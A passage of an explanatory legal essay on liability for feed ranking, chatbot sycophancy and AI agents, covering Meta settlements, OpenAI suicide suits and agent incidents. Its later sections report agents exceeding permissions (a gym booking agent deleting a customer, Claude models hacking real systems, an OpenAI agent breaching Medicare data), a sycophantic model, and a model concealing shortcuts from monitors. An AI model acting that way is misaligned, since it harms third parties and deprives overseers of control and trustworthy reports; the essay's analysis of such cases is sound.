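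None of the terms California lists would make Meta rank posts for a different goal. The closest is an optional feed that isn't personalised, which teenagers would have to choose. On X, only about a quarter of the users Gauthier and colleagues recruited had been using a chronological feed when they had the choice. Companies can also make an option inconvenient. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, but Meta's apps kept returning users to the personalised one. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of feed.

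A feed without personalisation can still reward engagement. If Instagram showed every teenager in Ohio the posts that drew the most comments that day, it would still rank jibes above holiday photos, even though it wasn't using anyone's history.

The auditor is the settlement's main advantage over the New Mexico order. According to the California Attorney General, the auditor will have "expansive access to information" and can take concerns to the states. MLex reports that the auditor will work with a committee of six attorneys general to decide whether Meta is keeping its promises, and that Meta whistleblowers consider this a key but imperfect part of the deal. But the auditor can hold Meta only to what it promised, and a rise in the comment weight might concern the auditor without breaking any of the published terms.

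In its settlement with the attorneys general, Meta could agree to changes that a state might not have been able to impose. AEI lists the objection that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a statute required them. A settlement is therefore the most likely way to get a different metric, since a company can give up a free-speech defence that a judge would have to respect. The attorneys general bargained for time limits, money and an auditor rather than new ranking weights, which are harder to explain to parents.

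### A numerical target for housing ads

In a 2022 settlement over housing ads, the US Justice Department persuaded Meta to change how a learned system behaves. Meta agreed to stop offering advertisers a tool that found people resembling their existing customers. Under the settlement, it also built the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who have seen an ad with the people who could have seen it.

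Suppose a letting agent's ad is open to an audience that is half women. Once enough people have seen the ad, Meta counts how many of the showings went to women and to each racial group. Facebook doesn't ask users their race, so Meta estimates it from surnames and neighbourhoods using census statistics. It also adds random noise to the totals to protect individuals' privacy.

The system then calculates the variance, which is roughly the share of showings that would have to move from one group to another for the two audiences to match. If women make up 50 per cent of the eligible audience but received only 350 of the first 1,000 showings, the variance is 15 per cent. To reduce it, the system adjusts later auctions so that the ad wins more often when the likely viewer would narrow the gap. It keeps measuring and adjusting until the campaign ends. Here women would need 450 of the next 1,000 showings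 to reduce the variance to 10 per cent, and 650 to remove it.

In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets for housing ads with more than 300 showings. By the end of that year, the variance by sex had to be 10 per cent or less for 91.7 per cent of those ads, and the variance by estimated race had to be 10 per cent or less for 81 per cent. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the figures and reported that Meta was meeting the targets. The court's oversight was due to run until June 2026.

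These terms are objective and measurable, unlike the State's requests in New Mexico. They are also fairly lenient. Ads open to equal numbers of men and women could always go to audiences that were 60 per cent men and still pass, and nearly one ad in five could miss the racial target by any amount.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, who had earlier compared the Domino's and Instacart ads, examined the system with a fourth researcher in 2025. They pointed out that the settlement measures how many times an ad is shown, not how many people see it. If Facebook shows an ad once each to 500 men and five times each to 100 women, the totals are equal, but five times as many men see it. Meta could also close a gap by showing the ad to fewer men, which would not help any women.

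Meta had met its targets, but when the researchers ran real ads, they found that the system reduced the variance while making it more expensive to reach each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. An alternative they tested reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

This settlement did not require anyone to find out why the original audiences were uneven, because the system makes the same correction whatever the cause. Meta can keep ranking ads by predicted clicks and bids as long as it corrects the result.

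The method would be hard to copy for a teenager's feed, which has no eligible audience to measure against. A regulator that limited dieting videos would also have to decide which videos are about dieting, and American courts would probably treat that as regulating content. The Justice Department only had to check who saw an ad, and the New Mexico ban likewise depends on who is introduced to whom.

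### Laws against personalised feeds

Unlike Biedscheid, legislators can bind every platform at once. New York passed the SAFE for Kids Act in June 2024, and California passed a similar law, SB 976, that September. Both prohibit platforms from giving users under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent.

Roughly, both states define a feed as addictive if it selects or ranks users' posts using information about the viewer or their device. There are exceptions, such as search results and posts from accounts the viewer has chosen to follow. Neither state's definition depends on the feed's metric or its effect on anyone.

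Under this definition, the feed that shows every teenager in Ohio the most-commented posts of the day would also be legal in California, even though it ranks by engagement. A feed that asked each teenager which posts had been worth their time, and learned from the answers, would need a parent's permission. Narayanan recommended something close to this second feed when he testified in New Mexico. The laws take away the data that makes an engagement metric powerful, but better metrics lose it too. In return, an inspector has the fairly simple task of checking whether the feed uses the child's personal history.

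New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the attorney general completes the rules her office proposed in September 2025. The trade group NetChoice sued to block California's law. In December 2024 a federal judge blocked the law's limits on notifications at night and during school hours, but allowed its restriction on feeds. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit also left the feed restriction in place, but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default.

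The Ninth Circuit held that whether a feed expresses anything depends on how each platform's algorithm works, so a trade group could not argue the point for all its members at once. The court did not decide that the restriction on feeds is constitutional. That November, Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own suits.

These rulings are nearly the opposite of the one in New Mexico. Biedscheid considered notifications and like counts safe to change and the algorithm probably protected. The federal courts stopped California from regulating notifications and like counts but let it keep restricting the algorithm. Some of the difference comes from procedure. Meta itself had proposed many of the measures Biedscheid adopted, and a judge who has found one company liable can justify narrower rules than a legislature writing for a whole industry. But as of late 2026, it is largely unclear which part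 of a feed the First Amendment protects.

### Choosing among the remedies

A court that wants to reduce the harm has roughly four kinds of remedy available, and they differ both in how easily anyone can check them and in what they assume about blame:

| Remedy | Example | How to check it | What it assumes about blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the metric | An invented cap on the comment weight in teenagers' feeds | Read the weights in use | The company chose the wrong goal |
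| Constrain the output | No suggesting minors to adult strangers; a 10 per cent limit on variance | Count suggestions or showings | The result was wrong, whatever produced it |
| Change a feature | No notifications at night | Watch a test account | People designed something harmful, apart from the ranking |
| Disclose and audit | Information screens; an independent auditor | Confirm that the screens appear and the auditor gets access | The company hid the risks, or outsiders know too little to say |

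These assumptions hold only loosely. A judge can order a landlord to fit smoke alarms after a fire without finding that the lack of alarms started it. Biedscheid blamed engagement optimisation as a whole, then chose remedies mostly because he could lawfully order them and later check compliance.

An order about a metric can be precise. A judge could tell Meta to give a comment no more than twice the weight of a like in teenagers' feeds, and an auditor with access to the weights in use could check that in an afternoon. But Meta could obey the cap and add a new term for time spent reading comments, which would favour many of the same posts. Li and Gao's simulation suggests that the cap might not help even without such evasion, and a judge would have no good evidence that it would protect anyone.

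Constraints on output do better on this point because what the inspector counts is close to the harm. If the system never suggests a child's account to adult strangers, they have one less way to find the child. Limits on features are less closely connected to the harm. Meta can prove that it sent no notifications at midnight, but not that the teenagers were asleep. Disclosure is weaker still, since most people learn to dismiss a banner that appears every week.

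Good evidence for a different metric would have to come from testing it. Meta could rank some teenagers' feeds by what they say they value and leave other teenagers' feeds unchanged. The auditor could then compare the two groups' sleep and the runs of harmful videos they saw. An order to run the trial might meet the same free-speech objection as an order to change the metric, so the trial would probably have to be part of a settlement. Biedscheid did order Meta to keep its library of platform data open to outside researchers, and let university review boards, instead of Meta, decide who qualifies. Those researchers can study what the current formula has shown people but can't run the feed with a different one.

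## Chatbots trained on users' approval

Unlike a ranking system, which only chooses among posts that people have written, a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes its own replies, so a company whose chatbot does harm can't blame an outside author. The company also chooses what training rewards, which is often human approval. The model learns to write what people rate highly, much as a feed learns to show what people click on, and people sometimes give high ratings to replies that are bad for them.

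### How ratings change a model

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then to imitate good answers written by people or other models. The next stage, reinforcement learning, uses users' approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them using several "reward signals", and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's rules, and whether users like it.

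People can't rate millions of responses by hand, so developers usually train a second model to predict the ratings. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other, and gives each response a score, r. In the standard formula, the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is:

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50 per cent chance of preferring either one, and a lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 73 per cent. The chatbot then learns to write whatever gets high scores, including anything the raters liked for a bad reason.

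The company also decides how much each signal counts, just as Facebook decided how many likes a comment was worth. Unlike ranking weights, reward weights change the model itself during training, so a company that regrets its choice has to retrain the model or go back to an older version.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to put his savings into a friend's café. Reply A points out that the café has lost money for two years. Reply B praises his courage. The company's main signal, which measures good advice, gives A 0.8 and B 0.5. The predicted chance of a thumbs-up is 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B. The engineers are considering two changes, one that adds the thumbs-up signal with a weight of 0.5 and another that happens to reduce the weight of the main signal from 1 to 0.8:

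| Weight of main signal | Weight of thumbs-up | Score of A | Score of B | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | A |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.80 | B |

Engineers who tested each change separately would approve both, and together the changes would teach the model to flatter.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot markedly sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". On Sunday 27 April the company changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

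OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It had also made changes involving users' feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's "early assessment" was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

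Most of this looks like a misspecified metric. Users tend to approve of agreeable replies, so a model that flattered them was doing what the new signal rewarded. But some of the behaviour may have been misgeneralisation. The model could have learned from ordinary chats about essays and business plans that agreement earns approval, and then agreed with someone who was about to do something reckless. If the primary signal would have penalised that reply, but training included few such conversations, the reward was sound and the model generalised wrongly from it. OpenAI could have investigated by retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, but it published no such experiment and didn't disclose the weights.

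OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't reveal the problem. Its offline evaluations, in which the model answers fixed sets of questions, "generally looked good", and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. But the A/B tests measured much the same thing as the new reward, since they track thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between two replies and patterns of use. A model that had learned to please people was therefore likely to do well in them.

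Some expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its published rules for its models discouraged it, but none of the tests required for launch measured it. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

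In an internal audit that it chose to publish, OpenAI blamed both the mix of reward signals and its own decision to launch. The decision to launch is easier for a court to judge. A jury would struggle to say how much a thumbs-up should count in training, but it can readily ask why a company that was discussing a risk didn't test for it. In its defence, OpenAI could say that its testers' warnings were vague and that it withdrew the update within days. It has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good.

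### Is a chatbot's reply a product or speech?

The first wrongful death suit against an AI company concerned Character.AI, an app whose chatbots act as companions. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with the app's characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google. Her claims included defective design, negligence and unfair trade practices.

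Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. It didn't rely on Section 230, which would have been a weak defence because the app itself had generated its characters' lines. In May 2025 Conway let most of the claims proceed (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025) and kept the founders and Google in the case. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, reported that Conway found sufficient allegations that Google had substantially helped Character.AI and knew of the danger.

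The headline of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) overstates how final the decision was. Judge Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions within it.

That line is hard to apply to sycophancy. It clearly separates a defect in the app, such as a missing age check, from expression, such as a character's opinion about death. A tendency to agree with whatever a user says appears only in the chatbot's words, but the company put it there through training, and it affects replies on every subject. A plaintiff would call it a design defect because engineers can reduce it without banning any idea. The company would answer that a judge can't recognise it without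 reading what the chatbot said and deciding it should have said something else.

No higher court has reviewed Conway's ruling. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury heard how the company had trained its characters.

A company that can't argue that someone else wrote its chatbot's words can still use the ordinary defences against liability for them. Thyagarajan reports in *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* that in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a party to a federal lawsuit. ChatGPT made up the statement itself, but the journalist who received it hadn't believed it, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Walters couldn't show that the company had been careless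 or that he had suffered any loss.

### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself on 11 April 2025. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that their son first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, that it became his closest confidant and drew him away from his family, and that it discussed methods of suicide with him. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

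He died two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so that update played no part. His parents blame the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI launched in May 2024. The faults they list include "heightened sycophancy", a memory full of intimate details, a humanlike manner and an "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement". OpenAI's account of the later update is at most evidence of how the company trained and tested its models, and can't prove any of these claims.

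It is also unclear whether OpenAI trained its models to prolong conversations. OpenAI doesn't list time spent as a consideration when it explains its reward signals. It does say that it looks at usage patterns in its A/B tests, so engagement could influence which version it releases even if training doesn't reward it directly. The Raines would need internal documents to show more than that.

The family's most specific allegations concern instructions that people wrote. They say ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI told the model to give users "a space" in which "to feel heard and understood", and never to change the subject or leave the conversation. They also say that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. Because these instructions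 were written down, the family doesn't have to infer a human choice from the model's behaviour.

The Raines say that OpenAI did this for engagement, and point out that their son's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. That fits their account, but a boy in growing distress might have turned to the chatbot more often under the old instructions too. OpenAI may also have thought that a flat refusal would leave a suicidal person feeling dismissed.

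The family also claims strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, they argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. If a court accepts this, they can win without proving whether the reward signals, the written instructions or the model's own mistakes produced the replies.

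### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Raine's death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It added that he had told ChatGPT he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

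The referrals could help either side. They suggest that OpenAI's safeguards worked at least some of the time and that the boy had other help within reach. They also suggest that the system detected that he was in danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation. The referrals may therefore be a weak defence, as they would be for a doctor who kept advising a patient to see a specialist while giving him the wrong treatment.

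Raine's history is a more serious problem for his family's case. The "eggshell plaintiff" rule that Judge Biedscheid applied in New Mexico determines how much a defendant owes for harm it caused, but the plaintiff must still prove causation. If Raine would probably have died at about the same time without ChatGPT, his vulnerability doesn't make the company liable.

His parents have better evidence on this question than most people who sue over a feed, because they have his conversations. A jury can read what he wrote, what the chatbot answered and what he did next. Engineers could also give the same messages to a model trained with different rewards and compare its replies, though the comparison would become less reliable as the conversation went on, as it would with a rescored feed.

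Malik reports two further defences, misuse and limited liability, in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. OpenAI's terms bar children from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission and limit what the company owes if something goes wrong. The terms are a weak defence here because minors can generally cancel their contracts. Misuse is potentially stronger, but in product liability it usually defeats a claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI evidently expected some users to talk about suicide, because it had written instructions on what ChatGPT should do when they did.

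### Meta's surprise

In the New Mexico case against Meta, Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, testified about how adults and adolescents could use Meta's chatbots for sexualised conversations. Meta argued that people weren't using the chatbots as it had instructed and intended, a defence the court bluntly answered in its judgment.

Judge Biedscheid noted that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how hard teenagers work to get round its age checks, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" when users misbehaved with its chatbots. He considered harmful use, whether malicious or mischievous, "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". The New Mexico First Judicial District Court ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots, and to prevent adults from using them to simulate or discuss such encounters with minors.

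This was one trial judge's ruling in a public nuisance case. His findings of fact on chatbots take up a single paragraph and don't estimate how often such conversations happened or how many children they harmed. But the reasoning applies to any company that releases a chatbot to the public. A company that trains a model to please users should expect some of them to ask it for things they shouldn't have.

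The order is also bolder than the rest of the judgment. Biedscheid refused to change Meta's ranking algorithms, partly because he thought the First Amendment and Section 230 probably protected them. He then barred Meta's chatbots from discussing certain subjects, without addressing either law in that part of the order. He may have thought Section 230 was irrelevant because the chatbots write their own replies. The First Amendment is harder to dismiss, and Meta could argue on appeal that a ban on romantic conversation restricts speech because of its subject.

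An inspector could check compliance by opening an account as a 15-year-old and trying to flirt with the chatbot. But a chatbot can give different answers to the same message, so it might refuse 99 times and flirt back on the hundredth. Meta must "prohibit and prevent" such conversations, a stricter standard than the 10 per cent tolerance in the housing settlement.

### The other suits

In November 2025, seven more suits followed the Raines', on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". If those warnings exist and predate the launch, they would be much better evidence of what OpenAI could foresee than its account of an update released a year later.

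In February 2026 a judge coordinated twelve California cases, including the Raines', over the Raines' objection. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also paused all twelve until a trial judge took over. By August Judge Ethan Schulman was handling the cases and had approved a team of lawyers to lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Four more people sued in October. One of the new suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died after using ChatGPT. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

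On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, four months after Florida had. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was manipulating users to increase engagement. The suit resembles the case that New Mexico's jury decided against Meta and has the same advantage, which is that a state can show that a company misled parents about a chatbot without proving which reward signal made the chatbot agreeable, or that the chatbot caused a particular child's death.

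### When the user kills someone else

The defence that a chatbot did not cause the harm is strongest when a user harms another person. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. His mother's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and Fortune (2025) called the suit the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide. Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI tried to halt the federal case because of the state one, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports his reasoning that the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims about the two deaths. A jury could decide,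 for example, that ChatGPT helped drive Soelberg to suicide but that his decision to kill his mother was too remote from anything OpenAI did.

OpenAI makes a similar argument in a lawsuit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The woman who sued says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The New York Court of Appeals accepted a comparable argument from the social media platforms in the Buffalo case.

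A chatbot company is in a weaker position than those platforms if the user told the chatbot what he was going to do. A platform could at best guess at a person's intentions from what he watches, whereas a user can state them outright to a chatbot and get a reply. OpenAI could still say that no employee read the messages. A court would then have to decide whether a company knows what users have told its model, or at least whether it should have built a system to alert someone.

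## Who answers when an AI agent does harm

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as booking appointments or running software, with little supervision. In August 2026 an Australian news report described an agent whose user wanted to reserve gym classes. The agent made changes in the gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on cyber security, cited the case as a warning that agents may achieve an objective in ways that conflict with the user's intentions.

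The fault could lie with the user, the model's developer, the company that turned the model into an assistant, or the gym, if its software let a stranger's agent edit the list. ASD advised users to approve an agent's actions and website operators to check their sites for weaknesses.

A lawyer suing over a feed can ask what weight the company gave to comments. An agent has no such short list of weights, and its developers, its user and the company that deploys it all help to set its goal. The developers train it on many practice tasks, each with its own way of scoring success, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a second model approves the answer. The user then adds a goal in plain words, and the company may add standing instructions and decide which accounts the agent can use.

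Unlike a ranking formula, an agent can also break an explicit instruction. If the gym user had told the agent to leave other people's bookings alone and it had removed the customer anyway, nobody could blame the user's wording.

The harm from a feed usually builds up over thousands of rankings, whereas an agent can cause it in one act. This makes the cause easier to prove, because a log of the agent's actions will show it removing the customer, with no need for survey statistics like Zachary Ward's. It also makes testing harder, because an A/B test can show whether users like a new agent but probably not whether it will do something disastrous once in a million tasks.

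### Two explanations for the same break-ins

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The tests required the models to break into a test machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's first account, the incidents arose in a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic called the incidents closer to "operational failures" than to failures of the models, which seemed to have treated everything they attacked as part of a simulation.

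In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and added a fourth incident. It still blamed the misconfiguration, but now also blamed the models for reckless behaviour and "biased reasoning", meaning they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious program into a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

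Anthropic's engineers tested the new explanation by restarting Mythos 5 at various points in the record and editing its input. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated it as covered by the exercise. When the engineers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it continued the attack much less often.

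These reruns come closer to isolating a cause than most experiments on feeds do. They also show two but-for causes of the same harm, as on the invented platform, where some injuries needed both the new metric and the new model. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. A more careful model would also have prevented them. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but in most reruns it carried on.

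Anthropic then searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The behaviour appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as training went on, which suggested to the company that its practice tasks didn't directly reward it. This makes the metric hard to blame, because if the developer can't identify a faulty reward using its own records and engineers, a plaintiff probably can't either.

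A negligence claim could succeed without establishing whether the metric or the learned behaviour was to blame. The company ran the models without the safeguards it puts on its public products, and nobody made sure the test environments were isolated. It had also described milder forms of the same behaviour in the safety documents it publishes with its models. In September it wrote that the incidents were not "a new kind of misalignment", a statement that would help show the harm was foreseeable.

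In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. A plaintiff claiming defective design would cite the newer models as proof that a safer design was possible. Anthropic could answer that nobody knew how to build the safer models when it tested Mythos 5.

The September account is still a company's judgement of itself. It is more believable than the July account because it is less flattering to Anthropic's product, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently. TechSpot quotes the company as admitting to a "failure of operational security" and saying that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

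### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Someone at OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then got into the Medicare site and took both public and non-public data. It was an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

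OpenAI says in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the government learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened. OpenAI says it should have handled its response better.

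OpenAI developed, deployed and used this agent, so it had nobody to share the blame with. The four-week delay between the security team's record and the email was also unrelated to what any model had learned. A regulator could penalise that delay without finding out why the agent broke in.

The break-in is harder to fit into existing law. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the break-in violated Australian law. Hacking offences generally require a person to have intended to gain access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended that. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced a regulator that could fine developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to manage serious risks and report incidents quickly.

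One recommendation is that officials consider a new crime. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), it would apply to a company that develops a model that does harm and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The crime would be a world first for AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, though Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent foreign bribery. A prosecutor wouldn't need to show that an executive wanted the harm or explain how training had produced it, but the company could defend itself by proving it had taken sensible precautions.

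The proposal as worded covers only the developer, which may be too narrow. In *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, Cai describes how agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions while Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing them. One agent created fake online identities. The developers had trained the models, but the institute chose the task and ran the test.

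### A penalty in the wrong place

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and engineers read it to see what an agent is trying to do. A court might want to read it too, but there is reason for caution. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google used a penalty to discourage a model from taking shortcuts and, in one training run, accidentally applied it to the written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

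Here Google, unlike Anthropic, could identify the faulty reward. The fault was a human mistake, since nobody had chosen to reward concealment. Someone who blames the metric could still hold a company responsible for such a mistake, just as a factory is responsible for setting a machine wrongly.

The larger problem is that if training can make a model leave its shortcuts out of its reasoning, a clean-looking explanation doesn't prove that the agent behaved well. Anthropic had a similar problem with Mythos 5 and admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its beliefs. It also found that one of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A log of an agent's actions is therefore better evidence than the agent's explanation of them.

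### An airline's chatbot and a hiring filter

In the first well-known case in which a company blamed its AI, the company lost. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares to his grandmother's funeral. It told him to book at full price and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline's policy required him to ask before flying. When he complained, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars.

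Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He didn't investigate what kind of software it was or why it had made the mistake. The decision was formally about negligence, but in practice Rivers judged the chatbot's answer. That was easy here because he could compare it with the policy on the airline's website. His ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned only the company that deployed the chatbot.

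In Mobley v. Workday, the defendant is the company that supplied the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that screened applicants with Workday's tools, and got none of them. Workday replied that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, let him sue Workday for discrimination on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In law an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, and here the agent was Workday, not its software. Mobley had alleged that the employers delegated to Workday the task of rejecting applicants, which a personnel manager would once have done.

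Lin wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose but allowed the one based on disparate impact, which doesn't require Mobley to show whether the fault lay in what the software was built to predict or in what it had learned. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. These rulings only let the case go ahead, but they make it harder for a supplier and its customer to avoid liability by blaming each other, since both could be liable for the same rejection.

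### What California's AB 316 forbids

California has banned Air Canada's argument. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Nobody seems to have won with that argument before the ban. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), calls it a theoretical defence that would probably have failed. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that the bill would remove arguments about foreseeability and careful design, and so lead to strict liability. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce wrote in a letter, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), that they understood the aim but feared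 judges would exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system had behaved.

The final text addresses them by still letting a defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the "comparative fault of any other person or entity". A defendant can use any of the three to argue again that nobody is to blame for learned behaviour.

For example, the developer of the gym agent can't argue that the agent removed the customer by its own decision, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected this of an agent that had handled 10,000 test bookings correctly. The same engineers would give much the same testimony for either argument, that nobody wrote the behaviour and no test had revealed it. According to an earlier analysis cited by the Assembly committee, the bill was meant to prevent defendants from arguing that an AI "acted unforeseeably", but the law as passed seems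 to allow that argument.

AB 316 may still affect causation. In the Buffalo case, the gunman's own decision to kill broke the chain of causation. One sensible reading of AB 316 is that an AI agent's decision can't do the same, so a developer couldn't treat the agent as an independent third party. The developer could still dispute what people should have expected of the agent.

A jury dividing fault also couldn't assign any to the agent, which is neither a person nor an entity in the law's usual sense. It would have to divide all the blame among the humans and companies involved. For example, it might assign 30 per cent to the developer, 50 per cent to the deployer and 20 per cent to the user.

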